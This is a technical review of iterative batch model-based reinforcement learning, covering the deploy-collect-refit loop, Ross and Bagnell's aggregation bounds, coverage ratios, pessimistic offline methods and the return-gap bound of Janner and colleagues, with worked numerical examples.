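# Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning with Learned Transition Models: Do Gains Accumulate Across Rounds?

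## The loop and how its progress is judged

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, using a numerical reward as feedback. Iterative batch reinforcement learning is a form used when trials on a system are expensive or risky. A decision rule, called the policy, runs unchanged on the system for a while and produces a batch of data. Engineers then train a new policy offline, install it and collect the next batch. In the model-based version, they first use the data to fit a transition model, a function that predicts how the system will respond to an action. They then train the policy on those predictions instead of on the system.

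The cycle often runs fewer than ten times. Each round should build on the last if a better policy reaches more useful parts of the system, the data collected there improves the model, and the improved model yields a better policy. Any of these steps can fail, and performance may also rise from round to round for some other reason.

### A controller for a plant

In *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024) ran their experiments at Siemens on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulator of typical industrial control problems. The simulated machine has to meet a given load, and it wears out and uses energy as it runs. The controller can adjust the machine's velocity, gain and shift.

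The *state* is the information the controller has about the machine at one time step: the load setpoint, the three settings, the current fatigue and the current consumption. Part of the machine's condition is hidden, so one set of readings may not be enough, and Najib and colleagues put fifteen past observations into the state. An *action* is an adjustment to the three settings. The *reward* is a number that arrives after every step, here the negative of the running cost. A *policy* $\pi$ maps states to actions. The Siemens team produced starting data with a crude policy that pushes every setting towards 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, with some random actions mixed in.

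The machine's own behaviour is a probability distribution $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ over the next state, given the current state and action. Nobody knows $p$ exactly. If the policy runs for $T$ steps, the resulting sequence of states and actions, $\tau$, is a *rollout*, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; with $\gamma = 1$ they all count the same. The aim is a policy with a high expected return $J(\pi)$. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues (2018), in *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers*, write the probability of a rollout as a product, which makes it easy to see where a learned model enters:

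$$P(\tau \mid \pi) = p(s_0) \prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The engineers know the factor $\pi$ because they chose it, but they don't know the transition factor. They replace it with a *transition model* $\hat{p}$. Rollouts drawn with $\hat{p}$ are *imagined rollouts*, and their average return is the *predicted return* $\hat{J}(\pi)$. The *real return* $J(\pi)$ can be measured only on the machine. Some methods assume that the reward for any state is known in advance, while others, including the Siemens method, learn the reward function from the same data.

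### One round

A round of the loop goes as follows.

1. **Deploy.** A policy runs on the machine and does not change while it runs. In the first round this may be the old controller, a human operator or random actions.
2. **Collect.** The log of the run yields $B$ transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed.
3. **Add.** The new transitions join those from earlier rounds in a dataset $D$.
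4. **Refit the model.** The usual recipe is to train a neural network $f_\phi$ to make the squared error $\|s_{t+1} - f_\phi(s_t, a_t)\|^2$ small on average over $D$.
5. **Optimise the policy.** Starting from a state in $D$, the policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state, the policy picks an action for that predicted state, and so on for a fixed number of steps (100 in the Siemens experiments). An optimiser adjusts the policy to raise the predicted return over many such rollouts.
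6. **Check and redeploy.** Engineers validate the new policy and then put it on the machine, which begins the next round.

Much of the simulation literature skips the check or merges it with the next deployment, so the run that tests a policy also supplies the next batch. The check matters more on a real plant. Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* that safe reinforcement learning methods often give no guarantee in practice when they use neural networks, and conclude that every policy needs validation before deployment.

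Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas (2021), in *Model-Based Micro-Data Reinforcement Learning*, use a planner to choose actions instead of training a separate policy. At each step, the planner tries 100 random ten-step action sequences in the model, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again. The planner never changes, so refitting the model changes the policy. They also describe how brittle the loop can be. The model has to train without supervision on datasets that differ in distribution and may vary in size by orders of magnitude. A single failed fit can derail all later rounds, because a bad model produces a bad policy, which then collects the next batch.

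### Choices within the loop

The outline leaves several decisions open, and they affect what a gain from one round to the next can mean.

The most basic choice in the loop is whether to keep old data. Methods commonly refit the transition model on all the data collected so far, which is known as data aggregation. Other components may use less of it. In BREMEN, the algorithm of Matsushima and colleagues, the model trains on all batches so far, but the new policy starts from an imitation of the behaviour in the latest batch only. *MBCAL* (2019), a paper on recommender systems, describes the policy update as training on the trajectories the current policy has just collected.

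Each round can train a policy from scratch or continue from the previous round's policy. Continuing takes less computation. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that the model often changes only slightly between rounds, in which case a few more optimisation steps from the last policy can be enough. But a later policy will then have had more optimisation in total than an earlier one, which makes it harder to tell what the new data contributed.

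An operator can deploy one policy or several in each round. The Siemens team deploys ten to cover more of the machine's behaviour, and judges progress by one of them. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, recommend testing two or more policies side by side, including a safe older one, so that the operator can explore without relying on an untested policy for the whole batch.

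When the loop ends, the experimenter must also choose which policy to return. Ross and Bagnell consider the best policy in the sequence, a random mixture of all of them, and the last one. The choice affects how to read the results, because a curve showing the performance of the best policy *so far* can never go down, even if the latest round produced a worse policy.

### Between offline and online learning

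Matsushima and colleagues compare the loop with related settings by counting deployments as well as samples. An algorithm that deploys a policy $I$ times and collects $B$ transitions each time uses $I \times B$ samples. Sample efficiency means keeping $I \times B$ low, and deployment efficiency means keeping $I$ low. The same number of samples can involve very different numbers of deployments. For example, a million transitions might come from one deployment, five deployments of 200,000 each, or a million deployments of one each.

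Offline reinforcement learning has $I = 1$. It takes a fixed dataset, produces a policy and stops. Online learning uses hundreds to millions of deployments. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that learns without a transition model, collects one sample per policy update, and Matsushima and colleagues put it at half a million to a million deployments on standard simulated-robot tasks. ME-TRPO, which does use a learned model, needs 100 to 300. Matsushima and colleagues still consider that a lot for practical settings, and they aimed for five to ten.

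The definition of $I$ counts distinct data-collection policies, so a Siemens-style round that deploys ten of them adds ten to $I$, even though the learner updates only once. Ten is the right number if the main burden is validating each policy, but one is closer if it is stopping the plant to install new software.

The iterative setting differs from online and offline learning in more than the value of $I$. Laroche and Tachet des Combes argue that an online learner can tolerate a bad policy because it can correct it promptly, whereas in the batch setting a bad policy stays in place until the batch ends. An offline method has good reason to be cautious because it gets only one attempt, but a method that will get further batches can lose by being too cautious now, because it never collects the data that a better policy would need. They call offline learning a "greedily myopic" study of the multi-batch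 problem.

They also drop the assumption that $B$ is constant. In a service with human users, people who have a bad experience leave, so the next batch shrinks. In their model, each user of batch $k$ brings in a random number of users for the next one, with average $\bar{g}_k$, so the size of a batch is the initial size multiplied by all the averages up to that point. If the policies converge to one under which each user brings in fewer than one new user in expectation, the pool eventually empties and learning ends with a finite dataset. If that expected number is above one, the pool grows geometrically with some probability. Industrial plants have no users to lose, but an operator who has seen a poor round may well cut the next trial short, which similarly reduces the data.

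### Where the loop and its names come from

Control engineers worked this way before the method had a name. As Ross and Bagnell describe the practice, engineers collect a first batch of data, fit a model, derive a controller and test it on the real system. If it performs badly, they collect more data where the model needs it and try again. Ross and Bagnell credit two earlier works with showing that this performs well. In *Robot learning from demonstration* (1997), Atkeson and Schaal had a robot arm learn to swing up a pendulum. The arm learned its reward function from a human demonstration and its model of the task from its own repeated attempts, since copying the demonstrated motion was not adequate. Abbeel and Ng analyzed the procedure theoretically in *Exploration and apprenticeship learning in reinforcement learning* (2005). After a teacher's demonstration, the learner repeatedly runs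 the policy that looks best under its current model, with no deliberate exploration. Under certain assumptions, it ends up performing nearly as well as the teacher.

Both works have a target to reach. The blog post *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control* summarizes the Abbeel and Ng algorithm as a loop that stops if the policy works well and otherwise adds the experience to the pool and refits. An engineer who follows that rule learns how many rounds it took to get an acceptable policy, but not whether another round would have helped.

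The setting later came to have several names. Matsushima and colleagues use the older term *semi-batch* for methods between online and offline. In *Reinforcement Learning in R* (2018), Pröllochs and Feuerriegel describe *growing batch* as often the preferred form for real-world problems, and Laroche and Tachet des Combes use that term interchangeably with *multi-batch*. *Guided Safe Shooting* (2022) treats *iterated batch*, growing batch and semi-batch as synonyms, while *Multi-timestep models for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts iterated batch with "pure batch", meaning offline. The Siemens paper uses *iterative batch* and *iterative offline* reinforcement learning. A round may also be called an "epoch" or "iteration". None of these names specifies a batch size. A batch is one episode in *Guided Safe Shooting* and at least 100,000 transitions in the BREMEN experiments,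 so results under the same label can describe very different amounts of learning per round.

### What would count as accumulation

Write $J_k$ for the real return of the policy that comes out of round $k$, and $g_k = J_k - J_{k-1}$ for the gain of that round. The return after $K$ rounds is then the starting return plus all the gains:

$$J_K = J_0 + g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_K$$

Gains accumulate if the later terms are still positive. The terms cannot stay equal forever, because no policy can exceed the best return the system allows, so even a loop that works perfectly will show shrinking gains as it nears that limit. Knowing the limit helps distinguish such a loop from one that has stalled. Kégl and colleagues ran their planner on the true dynamics of Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, where it earned a mean reward of 2.104 per step against 0.12 for random actions. They score every model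 on the scale between those two numbers. A loop whose curve is flat at 0.99 on that scale has nothing left to gain, while one whose curve is flat at 0.2 has stalled. The true dynamics of a real plant are unknown, so the limit is usually a guess.

At a minimum, **real return must rise from round to round by more than the noise**. Predicted return is an unreliable measure because the optimiser selected the policy for its high predicted return and may have done so by exploiting errors in the model. The noise has two sources. First, one policy run twice on the same machine gives two different returns, which is why experimenters run a policy several times and average, as Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues explain. Second, the entire loop, started again with a different random seed, produces different models, policies and batches. Only repeating the whole loop shows how large this second variation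 is. Ross and Bagnell repeated theirs 20 times, and Matsushima and colleagues five. This variation can easily hide a real effect. In *Multi-timestep models for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, models trained to predict several steps ahead gave better policies in offline learning on a cart-and-pole task, but in the iterated setting the returns varied so much that no significant difference remained.

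Even if the plant controller passes, with a clear improvement in each of four rounds, this does not show that the loop caused the gain. By the fourth round the model has four times as much data as in the first, and perhaps the old controller could have supplied that data just as well. The policy may also have had four times as much optimisation. If the first policy was unusually poor, almost any successor would look like an improvement. On a real machine, conditions may also have changed between rounds, for example because of maintenance or a lighter load.

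A **same-data comparison** controls for the volume of data by comparing $I$ rounds of $B$ transitions with a single round of $I \times B$ transitions, all collected by the starting policy. For the plant, this could be four rounds of 2,000 transitions against 8,000 from the old controller, ideally with equal computing time for both. If the loop does better, it mattered where the later policies collected their data. Ross and Bagnell ran an early comparison on a simulated helicopter learning to hover. Their iterative method and a batch method that always sampled from the same distribution each received 100 new transitions per iteration, and the iterative method did significantly better. According to Laroche and Tachet des Combes, plain model-based learning can produce worse policies from larger datasets, even on average, so the single large batch might not have beaten a small one either.

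A **frozen-model comparison** tests whether refitting the transition model contributed anything. It runs the same loop, with the same deployments and policy updates, but stops updating the model after an early round. The policy can still improve because it gets more optimisation, its imagined rollouts can start from states the machine has only recently visited, and in some algorithms it starts each round as an imitation of the latest real behaviour. If the frozen loop does as well as the full one, the gains came from those sources and refitting the model was unnecessary.

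A loop may beat its frozen version but do no better than training on one large batch collected by the old controller. In that case, refitting the model on more data helped, but the plant operator could have had the same benefit without deploying the intermediate policies.

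## Why one policy's data misleads the next, and what repetition guarantees

A transition model is most reliable near its training data, and a new policy tends to visit different states, so a batch collected by a later policy can be more useful than an equally large batch from the old controller. Ross and Bagnell formalized this with two performance bounds, one for a single batch and one for the repeated loop. Neither bound assumes that the model class contains an exact model of the real system.

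### The bound for one batch

Ross and Bagnell work with costs instead of rewards, so $J(\pi)$ here is a policy's expected total discounted cost and lower is better. The cost of each state and action is known, and $C_{rng}$ is the gap between the highest and the lowest. The learner draws state-action pairs from an exploration distribution $\nu$, observes what the system does next, fits the best available model and computes a policy $\hat\pi$ that does well in that model. For an industrial plant, $\nu$ could be the mix of states and actions in the old controller's log. Then, for any policy $\pi'$ chosen as a comparison,

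$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi') + \epsilon_{oc} + \frac{c^{\hat\pi} + c^{\pi'}}{2}\, H\, \epsilon_{prd}, \qquad H = \frac{\gamma\, C_{rng}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The planning error $\epsilon_{oc}$ is how much worse $\hat\pi$ is than $\pi'$ inside the model. A perfect optimiser brings it to zero or below. The model error $\epsilon_{prd}$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every possible next state, averaged over $\nu$. It ranges from 0 for a perfect model to 2 for one that predicts only next states that never occur. Engineers can't compute it from logs, which record single outcomes rather than probabilities, so they minimise a related quantity, usually the negative log-likelihood. To guarantee $\epsilon_{prd} = 0.01$ this way, they have to bring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions down to 0.00005.

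$H$ converts prediction error into cost. It contains one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because the model can err at every step, and a second because one wrong prediction can make every later step wrong.

That leaves the coverage ratio,

$$c^{\pi} = \sup_{s,a} \frac{D_{\pi}(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}$$

where $D_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of its time that $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The ratio is 1 if the policy behaves exactly as the data do, and it is larger otherwise.

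The proof compares the real costs of $\hat\pi$ and $\pi'$ in three steps. It replaces the real cost of $\hat\pi$ with its predicted cost, compares the two policies inside the model, and then replaces the predicted cost of $\pi'$ with its real cost. The middle step adds $\epsilon_{oc}$. Each of the other two adds at most $H/2$ times the model's average error on the state-action pairs visited by the policy whose cost it replaces. The training data only give the error under $\nu$. But if a policy visits no pair more than $c$ times as often as $\nu$ does, the model's average error on that policy's pairs is at most $c\,\epsilon_{prd}$, and adding up the steps gives the bound.

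The ratio $c^{\pi'}$ depends on the comparison policy, and no method can be expected to match a policy that spends its time where there are hardly any data. The ratio $c^{\hat\pi}$ depends on the new policy, which does not exist yet when the operator collects the batch. Suppose the old plant controller keeps the velocity near 50 and exceeds 90 in one step out of 10,000. A new policy that spends half its time above 90 has a ratio of at least 5,000. If the old controller never exceeds 90, the ratio is infinite, and Ross and Bagnell note that the new policy can then be arbitrarily worse than the old controller.

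They also expect something close to this worst case in practice, because the optimiser steers towards places where scarce data have led the model to underestimate the cost.

One defence is to sample every state-action pair equally often, so that with 1,000 states and 10 actions, no policy can have a ratio above 10,000. But that limit multiplies the model error and grows with the size of the problem. Uniform sampling also usually requires putting the system into any chosen state, which few plant operators can do.

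### Adding the new policy's own data

The second bound belongs to a loop that Ross and Bagnell adapted from DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method for imitation learning. In the original method, an expert labels the states that the learner's own mistakes lead it into, and the learner trains on those as well. In the model-based version, the real system supplies the labels by responding to the learner's actions. The steps are:

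1. Start with some initial model and compute a policy $\pi_1$ from it.
2. In round $n$, collect $m$ transitions. For each one, toss a fair coin. On heads, draw a state-action pair from $\nu$. On tails, run the current policy $\pi_n$ from the start, stop with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step, and keep the last transition.
3. Refit the model on all the data so far and compute $\pi_{n+1}$.

Keeping only the last transition of each run gives the samples exactly the distribution $D_{\pi_n}$ that the proof requires. It also wastes most of the data, since a run lasts ten steps on average when $\gamma = 0.9$.

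Half of each batch now comes from $\pi_n$, so the error measured on the batch already includes the model's error on that policy's states. The bound still needs a ratio only for the comparison policy. The penalty in round $n$ is at most $c^{\pi'} H$ times the model's error on the mixed batch.

The engineers fitted the model for round $n$ before that batch existed, so its error on the batch could be large. Online learning handles this by treating model fitting as a repeated game in which the learner commits to a model, receives a batch whose distribution may depend on that choice, and incurs a loss equal to the model's prediction error. A fitting rule is called *no-regret* if its average loss exceeds that of the best single model, picked in hindsight, by an amount that goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. Refitting on all past data with some regularisation has this property for many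 convex losses, even if an adversary picks the batches. If a policy leads to situations the model predicts poorly, the loss for that round is high, but the data stays in the dataset for later fits. Such rounds cannot keep the average loss high forever unless every model in the class does badly too.

The resulting theorem is that, for any policy $\pi'$,

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\bar\pi) \le J(\pi') + \bar\epsilon_{oc} + c^{\pi'} H\,[\,\bar\epsilon_{mdl} + \bar\epsilon_{rgt}\,]$$

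Here $\hat\pi$ is the best of the $N$ policies, $\bar\pi$ is a mixture that picks one of them at random at the start of each run, and $\bar\epsilon_{oc}$ is the planning error averaged over rounds. $\bar\epsilon_{mdl}$ is the error of the best model in the class on the combined data distribution of all rounds. The regret $\bar\epsilon_{rgt}$ goes to zero as the number of rounds $N$ grows, provided the fitting rule is no-regret. The bound no longer contains the unknown ratio $c^{\hat\pi}$.

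Training a neural network is a non-convex problem, so the no-regret condition has not been proven for the transition models in common use today.

### The two penalties in numbers

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, costs lie between 0 and 1, the model error is 0.01, planning is perfect, $c^{\hat\pi} = 50$ and $c^{\pi'} = 2$. Then $H = 0.9/0.01 = 90$, and the one-batch penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}(50 + 2) \times 90 \times 0.01 = 23.4$. No two policies differ by more than $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ in total cost, so this bound holds for every policy and is useless as a guarantee. The iterative penalty is $2 \times 90 \times 0.01 = 1.8$.

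The comparison is too favourable to the loop, because the two values of 0.01 measure different things. In the one-batch bound, 0.01 is the error on $\nu$. In the iterative theorem, it is $\bar\epsilon_{mdl} + \bar\epsilon_{rgt}$ on the mixed data. A model class that can fit the old controller's narrow range of behaviour may do much worse on data from many policies. With these ratios, the iterative penalty stays below 10 only while the mixed error is under about 0.056, and it reaches 23.4 at an error of 0.13.

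A penalty can exceed the largest possible loss because of how the standard proof adds up errors. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the proof counts newly misplaced probability at every step, so the total can exceed 1. They get a tighter bound by tracking how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap. In the example, a ratio of 50 allows an average error of $50 \times 0.01 = 0.5$ on the new policy's states, which accounts for 22.5 of the 23.4. For an error of 0.5 at every state, the bound of Lobel and Parr is 6.9. For an error of 0.01, the standard bound is 0.45 and theirs is 0.43. Their result assumes a cap on the error in every state, while Ross and Bagnell use an average, so it can't simply replace the term in the theorem. It does suggest that the one-batch case is less bad than the 23.4 implies, although a possible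 loss of 6.9 out of 10 is still severe.

The theorem also does not guarantee that any particular round will improve on the one before. It bounds the average cost over the sequence, and therefore the cost of the best policy, but a good policy can still be followed by a terrible one. The guarantee covers the last policy only if the policies' behaviour settles into a small region. Ross and Bagnell do not prove that it will, though they found that the last policy often did as well as the best. Identifying the best policy takes real trials, and running the mixture means sometimes running the early, bad policies.

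The theorem also gives a stronger guarantee for many small rounds than for a few large ones. Regret typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ rounds, which is 0.45 after five rounds and 0.1 after a hundred. The additional error from finite samples shrinks with the total number of transitions, $N \times m$. Larger batches therefore reduce sampling noise but, in this analysis, do not make up for having few rounds. The finite-sample results that Ross and Bagnell work out in detail use one transition per round, far fewer than a batch of 100,000.

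### The helicopter experiment

The simulated helicopter has a 21-dimensional state and four controls. Ross and Bagnell gave it two tasks, hovering and a "nose-in funnel", in which it circles a vertical axis four times with its nose pointing inwards. The models were linear. In one version of the hover task, the controls took effect one time step late. The models were based on the current state alone, so none of them could represent the delay.

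The experiments used three exploration distributions. The first added small random noise to the states and actions of the desired flight path, the second came from an expert controller, and the third came from the same expert with noise in its controls. Both the one-batch learner and the loop used each distribution in turn as $\nu$. Hovering ran for 50 rounds of 100 transitions, or 100 rounds with the delay, and the funnel ran for 100 rounds of 500 transitions.

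The loop reached good performance on every task with all three exploration distributions. In each version of the hover task, the one-batch learner did so with only one of the three. An engineer who started with the right one might have seen little need for further rounds, but would have had to know which one to choose.

The loop eventually beat the expert at hovering. The expert's controller came from a linear approximation of the true dynamics around the hover point, but the noise and delay kept pushing the helicopter away from that point. The loop instead fitted its linear model to the states the helicopter reached.

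Ross and Bagnell also compared the even split between old and new data with Abbeel and Ng's older algorithm, in which the expert supplies data only in the first round. That algorithm improved on its initial policy and then levelled off, which they attribute to the lack of further expert data. After 50 equal rounds, expert data make up 2% of such a dataset, and a model can fit the other 98% well while being wrong about flight under a good policy. So a loop that collects new data and refits on all of it can still stall if the useful exploration data become too small a share of the total.

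A policy-gradient method with no transition model improved only slightly with 100 samples per round. With 500 per round, its average total cost was still about 15,000 after 100 rounds.

Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, reran the helicopter task with ten random seeds. Their method makes a single improvement step along the desired flight path in each new model instead of searching for the best policy. With the same real data, it learned a better policy than the original loop and made far fewer calls to the planner. Their bound explains part of this result. Unlike the original bound, it does not depend on how badly the expert appears to perform in the learned model, which nothing in the loop controls. But the coverage ratio now multiplies the planning error too, so bad exploration data hurt more.

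### When no model in the class fits

If every model in the class is wrong on the combined data, $\bar\epsilon_{mdl}$ stays above zero, and the guaranteed bound cannot fall below $c^{\pi'} H \bar\epsilon_{mdl}$ however many rounds are run. Ross and Bagnell state that either the loop finds a good policy or no model in the class has low error on the data it collected. In the second case, the high training error shows engineers that they need a better model class. They don't get this warning when learning from one batch, because the model can have low training error and still yield a bad policy.

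Learning from one batch also has an error floor, which the coverage ratio can raise. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) proves that ordinary least squares can have this larger error even with infinite data. When some function in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth everywhere, least squares may still select another that is correct except in one small region, where it is very wrong. This can happen because the two functions have nearly the same average error on the training data. If the test distribution concentrates on that region, the squared error grows from $\varepsilon^2$ to almost $C\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ is the largest ratio of test density to training density. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 25$, it grows from 0.01 to nearly 0.25.

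Amortila and colleagues change the regression method but keep the same data. Their method compares each pair of candidate functions only at points where the two clearly disagree, so small advantages elsewhere can't offset very large errors in one region. This removes the factor $C$, but only if some candidate is close to the true function everywhere. They apply the method to estimating the long-run value of actions, not to transition models.

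More rounds can even entrench the wrong model. Vemula and colleagues built a small decision problem in which only the first choice matters, and gave the learner two models, one accurate only for the first choice and the other accurate only for everything after it. Fitting by likelihood, the learner settled on the second model because it predicted more transitions correctly, and the policy got the first choice wrong. They fixed this by weighting each prediction error by its effect on predicted cost. That weighting requires evaluating the policy accurately in the model, which is difficult in large problems.

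Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem in Shooter, a simple game in which a spaceship fires at targets with moving bullseyes. The model predicts each pixel from the current image, which doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving, so it makes errors there even though it can predict everything else perfectly. When planning feeds the model's predictions back in as inputs, these small errors produce images unlike any in the training data, and within a few steps the targets start to vanish from the predictions. The model with the lowest possible one-step error was useless for planning, but other models in the same class made the same errors on real images and recovered from them.

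Talvitie changed the loop so that the model also trains on its own flawed predictions, with the real next image as the target. Averaged over 50 trials, this version learned a good policy where the standard one failed. When the bullseyes stood still and a perfect model was available, the standard version did better. The guarantee for the new version requires a deterministic environment, planning rollouts whose actions don't depend on the state, and a separate model for each step of the rollout. When one model was used for all the steps, performance rose in early rounds and then fell as the training rollouts grew longer, even though the model class contained a perfect model. Correcting one large error changed the model's inputs in the next round, sometimes for the worse, and errors led to more errors.

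*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) also learns the reward function from the model's flawed predictions. Performance can then be good even if the model class contains no accurate transition model, as long as some reward function assigns the right rewards to the incorrectly predicted states.

New data can also fail to help when a correct model is available. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a large language model writes the transition model as program code. The experiments applied the DAgger recipe by labelling the states that the current policy visited and generating the transition model again. The new data removed the distribution mismatch and contained examples that revealed a rare rule, but the language model still failed to infer it. In the theorem's terms, the fitting step was not no-regret.

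### Where the exploration data come from

The theorem still contains $c^{\pi'}$, so it is informative only if $\nu$ covers what some good policy does. Ross and Bagnell suggest taking $\nu$ from expert demonstrations, a desired trajectory, or an existing controller with some random actions added. They also assume that the learner can draw new samples from $\nu$ in every round. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hybrid RL* that being able to restart a system from a chosen distribution often amounts to having a detailed simulator. They instead use a fixed offline dataset and add data from the current policy in each round.

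Their algorithm has no transition model, but it mixes data in the same way. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where exploration is difficult, it used 100,000 logged transitions and learned nearly ten times as fast as an online method designed for the game. An offline method given only the logged data failed completely, even on the easiest of the three datasets, which came entirely from an expert policy.

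*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025), a more recent robotics paper, trains its transition model on both expert demonstrations and the learner's own runs, on the same reasoning that the model has to be accurate only in the states the expert and the learner visit. On 12 simulated manipulation problems, its method beat a policy trained to imitate the same demonstrations. The imitation policy did not learn from runs of its own, so the result is better evidence for further interaction in general than for combining these two sources of data.

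Without good exploration data, the learner has to find the important states itself. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that this is feasible for online learning if *some* distribution covers every policy reasonably well, even if nobody knows which. In early rounds, a new policy may visit states that are rare in the past data, and the ratio of its visit frequency to theirs can be enormous. The proof shows that such states contribute little on average over many rounds. This result applies to algorithms that explore on purpose, whereas a loop that always deploys the policy with the best predicted return may never visit those states.

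### Pessimism as an alternative to more rounds

Because the trouble comes from policies that stray from the data, a learner can also get rid of $c^{\hat\pi}$ with a single batch by distrusting those policies. In *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) object to theories that require the data to cover every possible policy. In hospital records, for example, treatments with a poor prognosis may be absent for many conditions, which makes the required ratio huge even though good treatment is well documented. Their algorithm, which has no transition model, assigns the lowest possible value to any state-action pair that is too rare in the data. It then performs comparably to the best policy that stays within well-covered state-action pairs.

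*Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) obtains such a guarantee with a transition model. The learner keeps every model that explains the batch about as well as the best one does, scores each policy under the least favourable of those models, and picks the policy with the highest score. The batch needs to cover only the comparison policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) adds that the model-based version needs no extra data to search a large set of policies, because the model fit does not depend on them.

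In theory, one pessimistic batch achieves much of what the loop does, which weakens any case for further rounds that rests on $c^{\hat\pi}$ alone. But the 2021 guarantee requires the true system to be in the model class, and Ross and Bagnell's does not. The search over policies and models is also hard to carry out. Song and colleagues observe that pessimistic methods with proven guarantees are either computationally intractable or need strong extra conditions. Finally, a learner with a single batch sees only what the old controller tried and gets no later data that could expose a mistake.

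## How model error limits the gain within a round

Between two deployments, the optimiser may run the policy through the transition model many thousands of times with no new real data to correct the model. The gain from the round therefore depends on how far the engineers can trust the predicted return.

### Errors along an imagined rollout

An imagined rollout starts from one real state. From the second step on, the model's input is its own previous prediction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how a model that is accurate over one step can still fail over many, because small errors feed back into later predictions.

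Lobel and Parr give a two-state example of how much this can matter. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model gives it a 1% chance per step of breaking down and earning nothing afterwards. Each one-step prediction is off by only one percentage point, but the predicted chance that the machine is still running after 100 steps is 37%. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the predicted return is 9.2 and the real return is 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the predicted return is 50 and the real return is 100. Lobel and Parr prove that if a model's one-step errors are no larger than this in any state, its predicted return for a fixed policy cannot be further off than in this example.

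The model can also err in the other direction and fail to predict a breakdown that occurs on the real machine. This error is more dangerous because an optimiser searches for high predicted return.

### The return-gap bound

In a real round the policy changes too, and engineers can measure the model's error only on data from the old policy. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, derived a bound for this situation. It uses two quantities:

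- $\epsilon_m$ is the model error on the data-collecting policy $\pi_D$. At each time step, take the total variation distance between the real and predicted distributions of the outcome, averaged over the states $\pi_D$ reaches at that step. $\epsilon_m$ is the largest of these averages. Total variation is half the sum of absolute differences that Ross and Bagnell use, so it runs from 0 to 1.
- $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the new policy has moved. It is the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the action probabilities of $\pi$ and $\pi_D$. At 0.01, the new policy shifts at most 1% of the probability to other actions in any state.

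If no reward exceeds $r_{max}$ in size, then

$$J(\pi) \ge \hat J(\pi) - \frac{2 r_{max}}{1-\gamma}\left[2\epsilon_\pi + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)\right]$$

The proof has three steps.

1. If two processes start alike and differ by at most $\delta$ per step, their state distributions differ by at most $t\delta$ after $t$ steps.
2. For two policies in two systems, $\delta$ is $\epsilon_m + \epsilon_\pi$. Discounting the drift and adding it up brings in $\sum_t t\gamma^t = \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. The returns therefore differ by at most $2\gamma r_{max}(\epsilon_m + \epsilon_\pi)/(1-\gamma)^2$, plus $2r_{max}\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ because the policies choose different actions even in the same state.
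3. The model error is known only on the old policy's states, so the proof goes through the old policy. It first compares $J(\pi)$ with $J(\pi_D)$, where only the policy differs, and then $J(\pi_D)$ with $\hat J(\pi)$, where both differ. Adding the two gaps gives the bound, with $\epsilon_\pi$ counted twice.

Take $r_{max} = 1$ and $\epsilon_m = \epsilon_\pi = 0.01$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the two gaps are 2.0 and 3.8, so the penalty is 5.8 against a maximum return of 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is 598 against a maximum return of 100, so the guarantee is vacuous. If rewards can't be negative, the penalty can be halved to 299, but that is still almost three times the maximum return.

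### What the bound is good for

Janner and colleagues' theorem can limit the loss in a round but can't guarantee a gain. They present it as a way to ensure steady improvement, because the real return must rise if the predicted return rises by more than the penalty. But their proof implies that the predicted return can never rise that much. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the second gap means that the new policy's predicted return is at most 3.8 above the old policy's real return. Subtracting the penalty of 5.8 leaves a guaranteed return at least 2.0 below what the old policy earned. The first gap guarantees that the real return falls by no more than 2.0, without any model. The algebra is the same for all values of $\gamma$ and both errors.

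The bound is still useful for guiding design. The effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ enters squared, so lengthening it tenfold makes the penalty about a hundred times larger, whereas halving the model error at best halves the penalty. The bound also makes no assumption about how well the model generalises beyond the old policy's states, which is why $\epsilon_\pi$ adds so much to the penalty. If the error under the *new* policy were known to be 0.01, the penalty at $\gamma = 0.9$ would be 1.8 instead of 5.8. But measuring that error requires running the new policy, which also reveals its real return.

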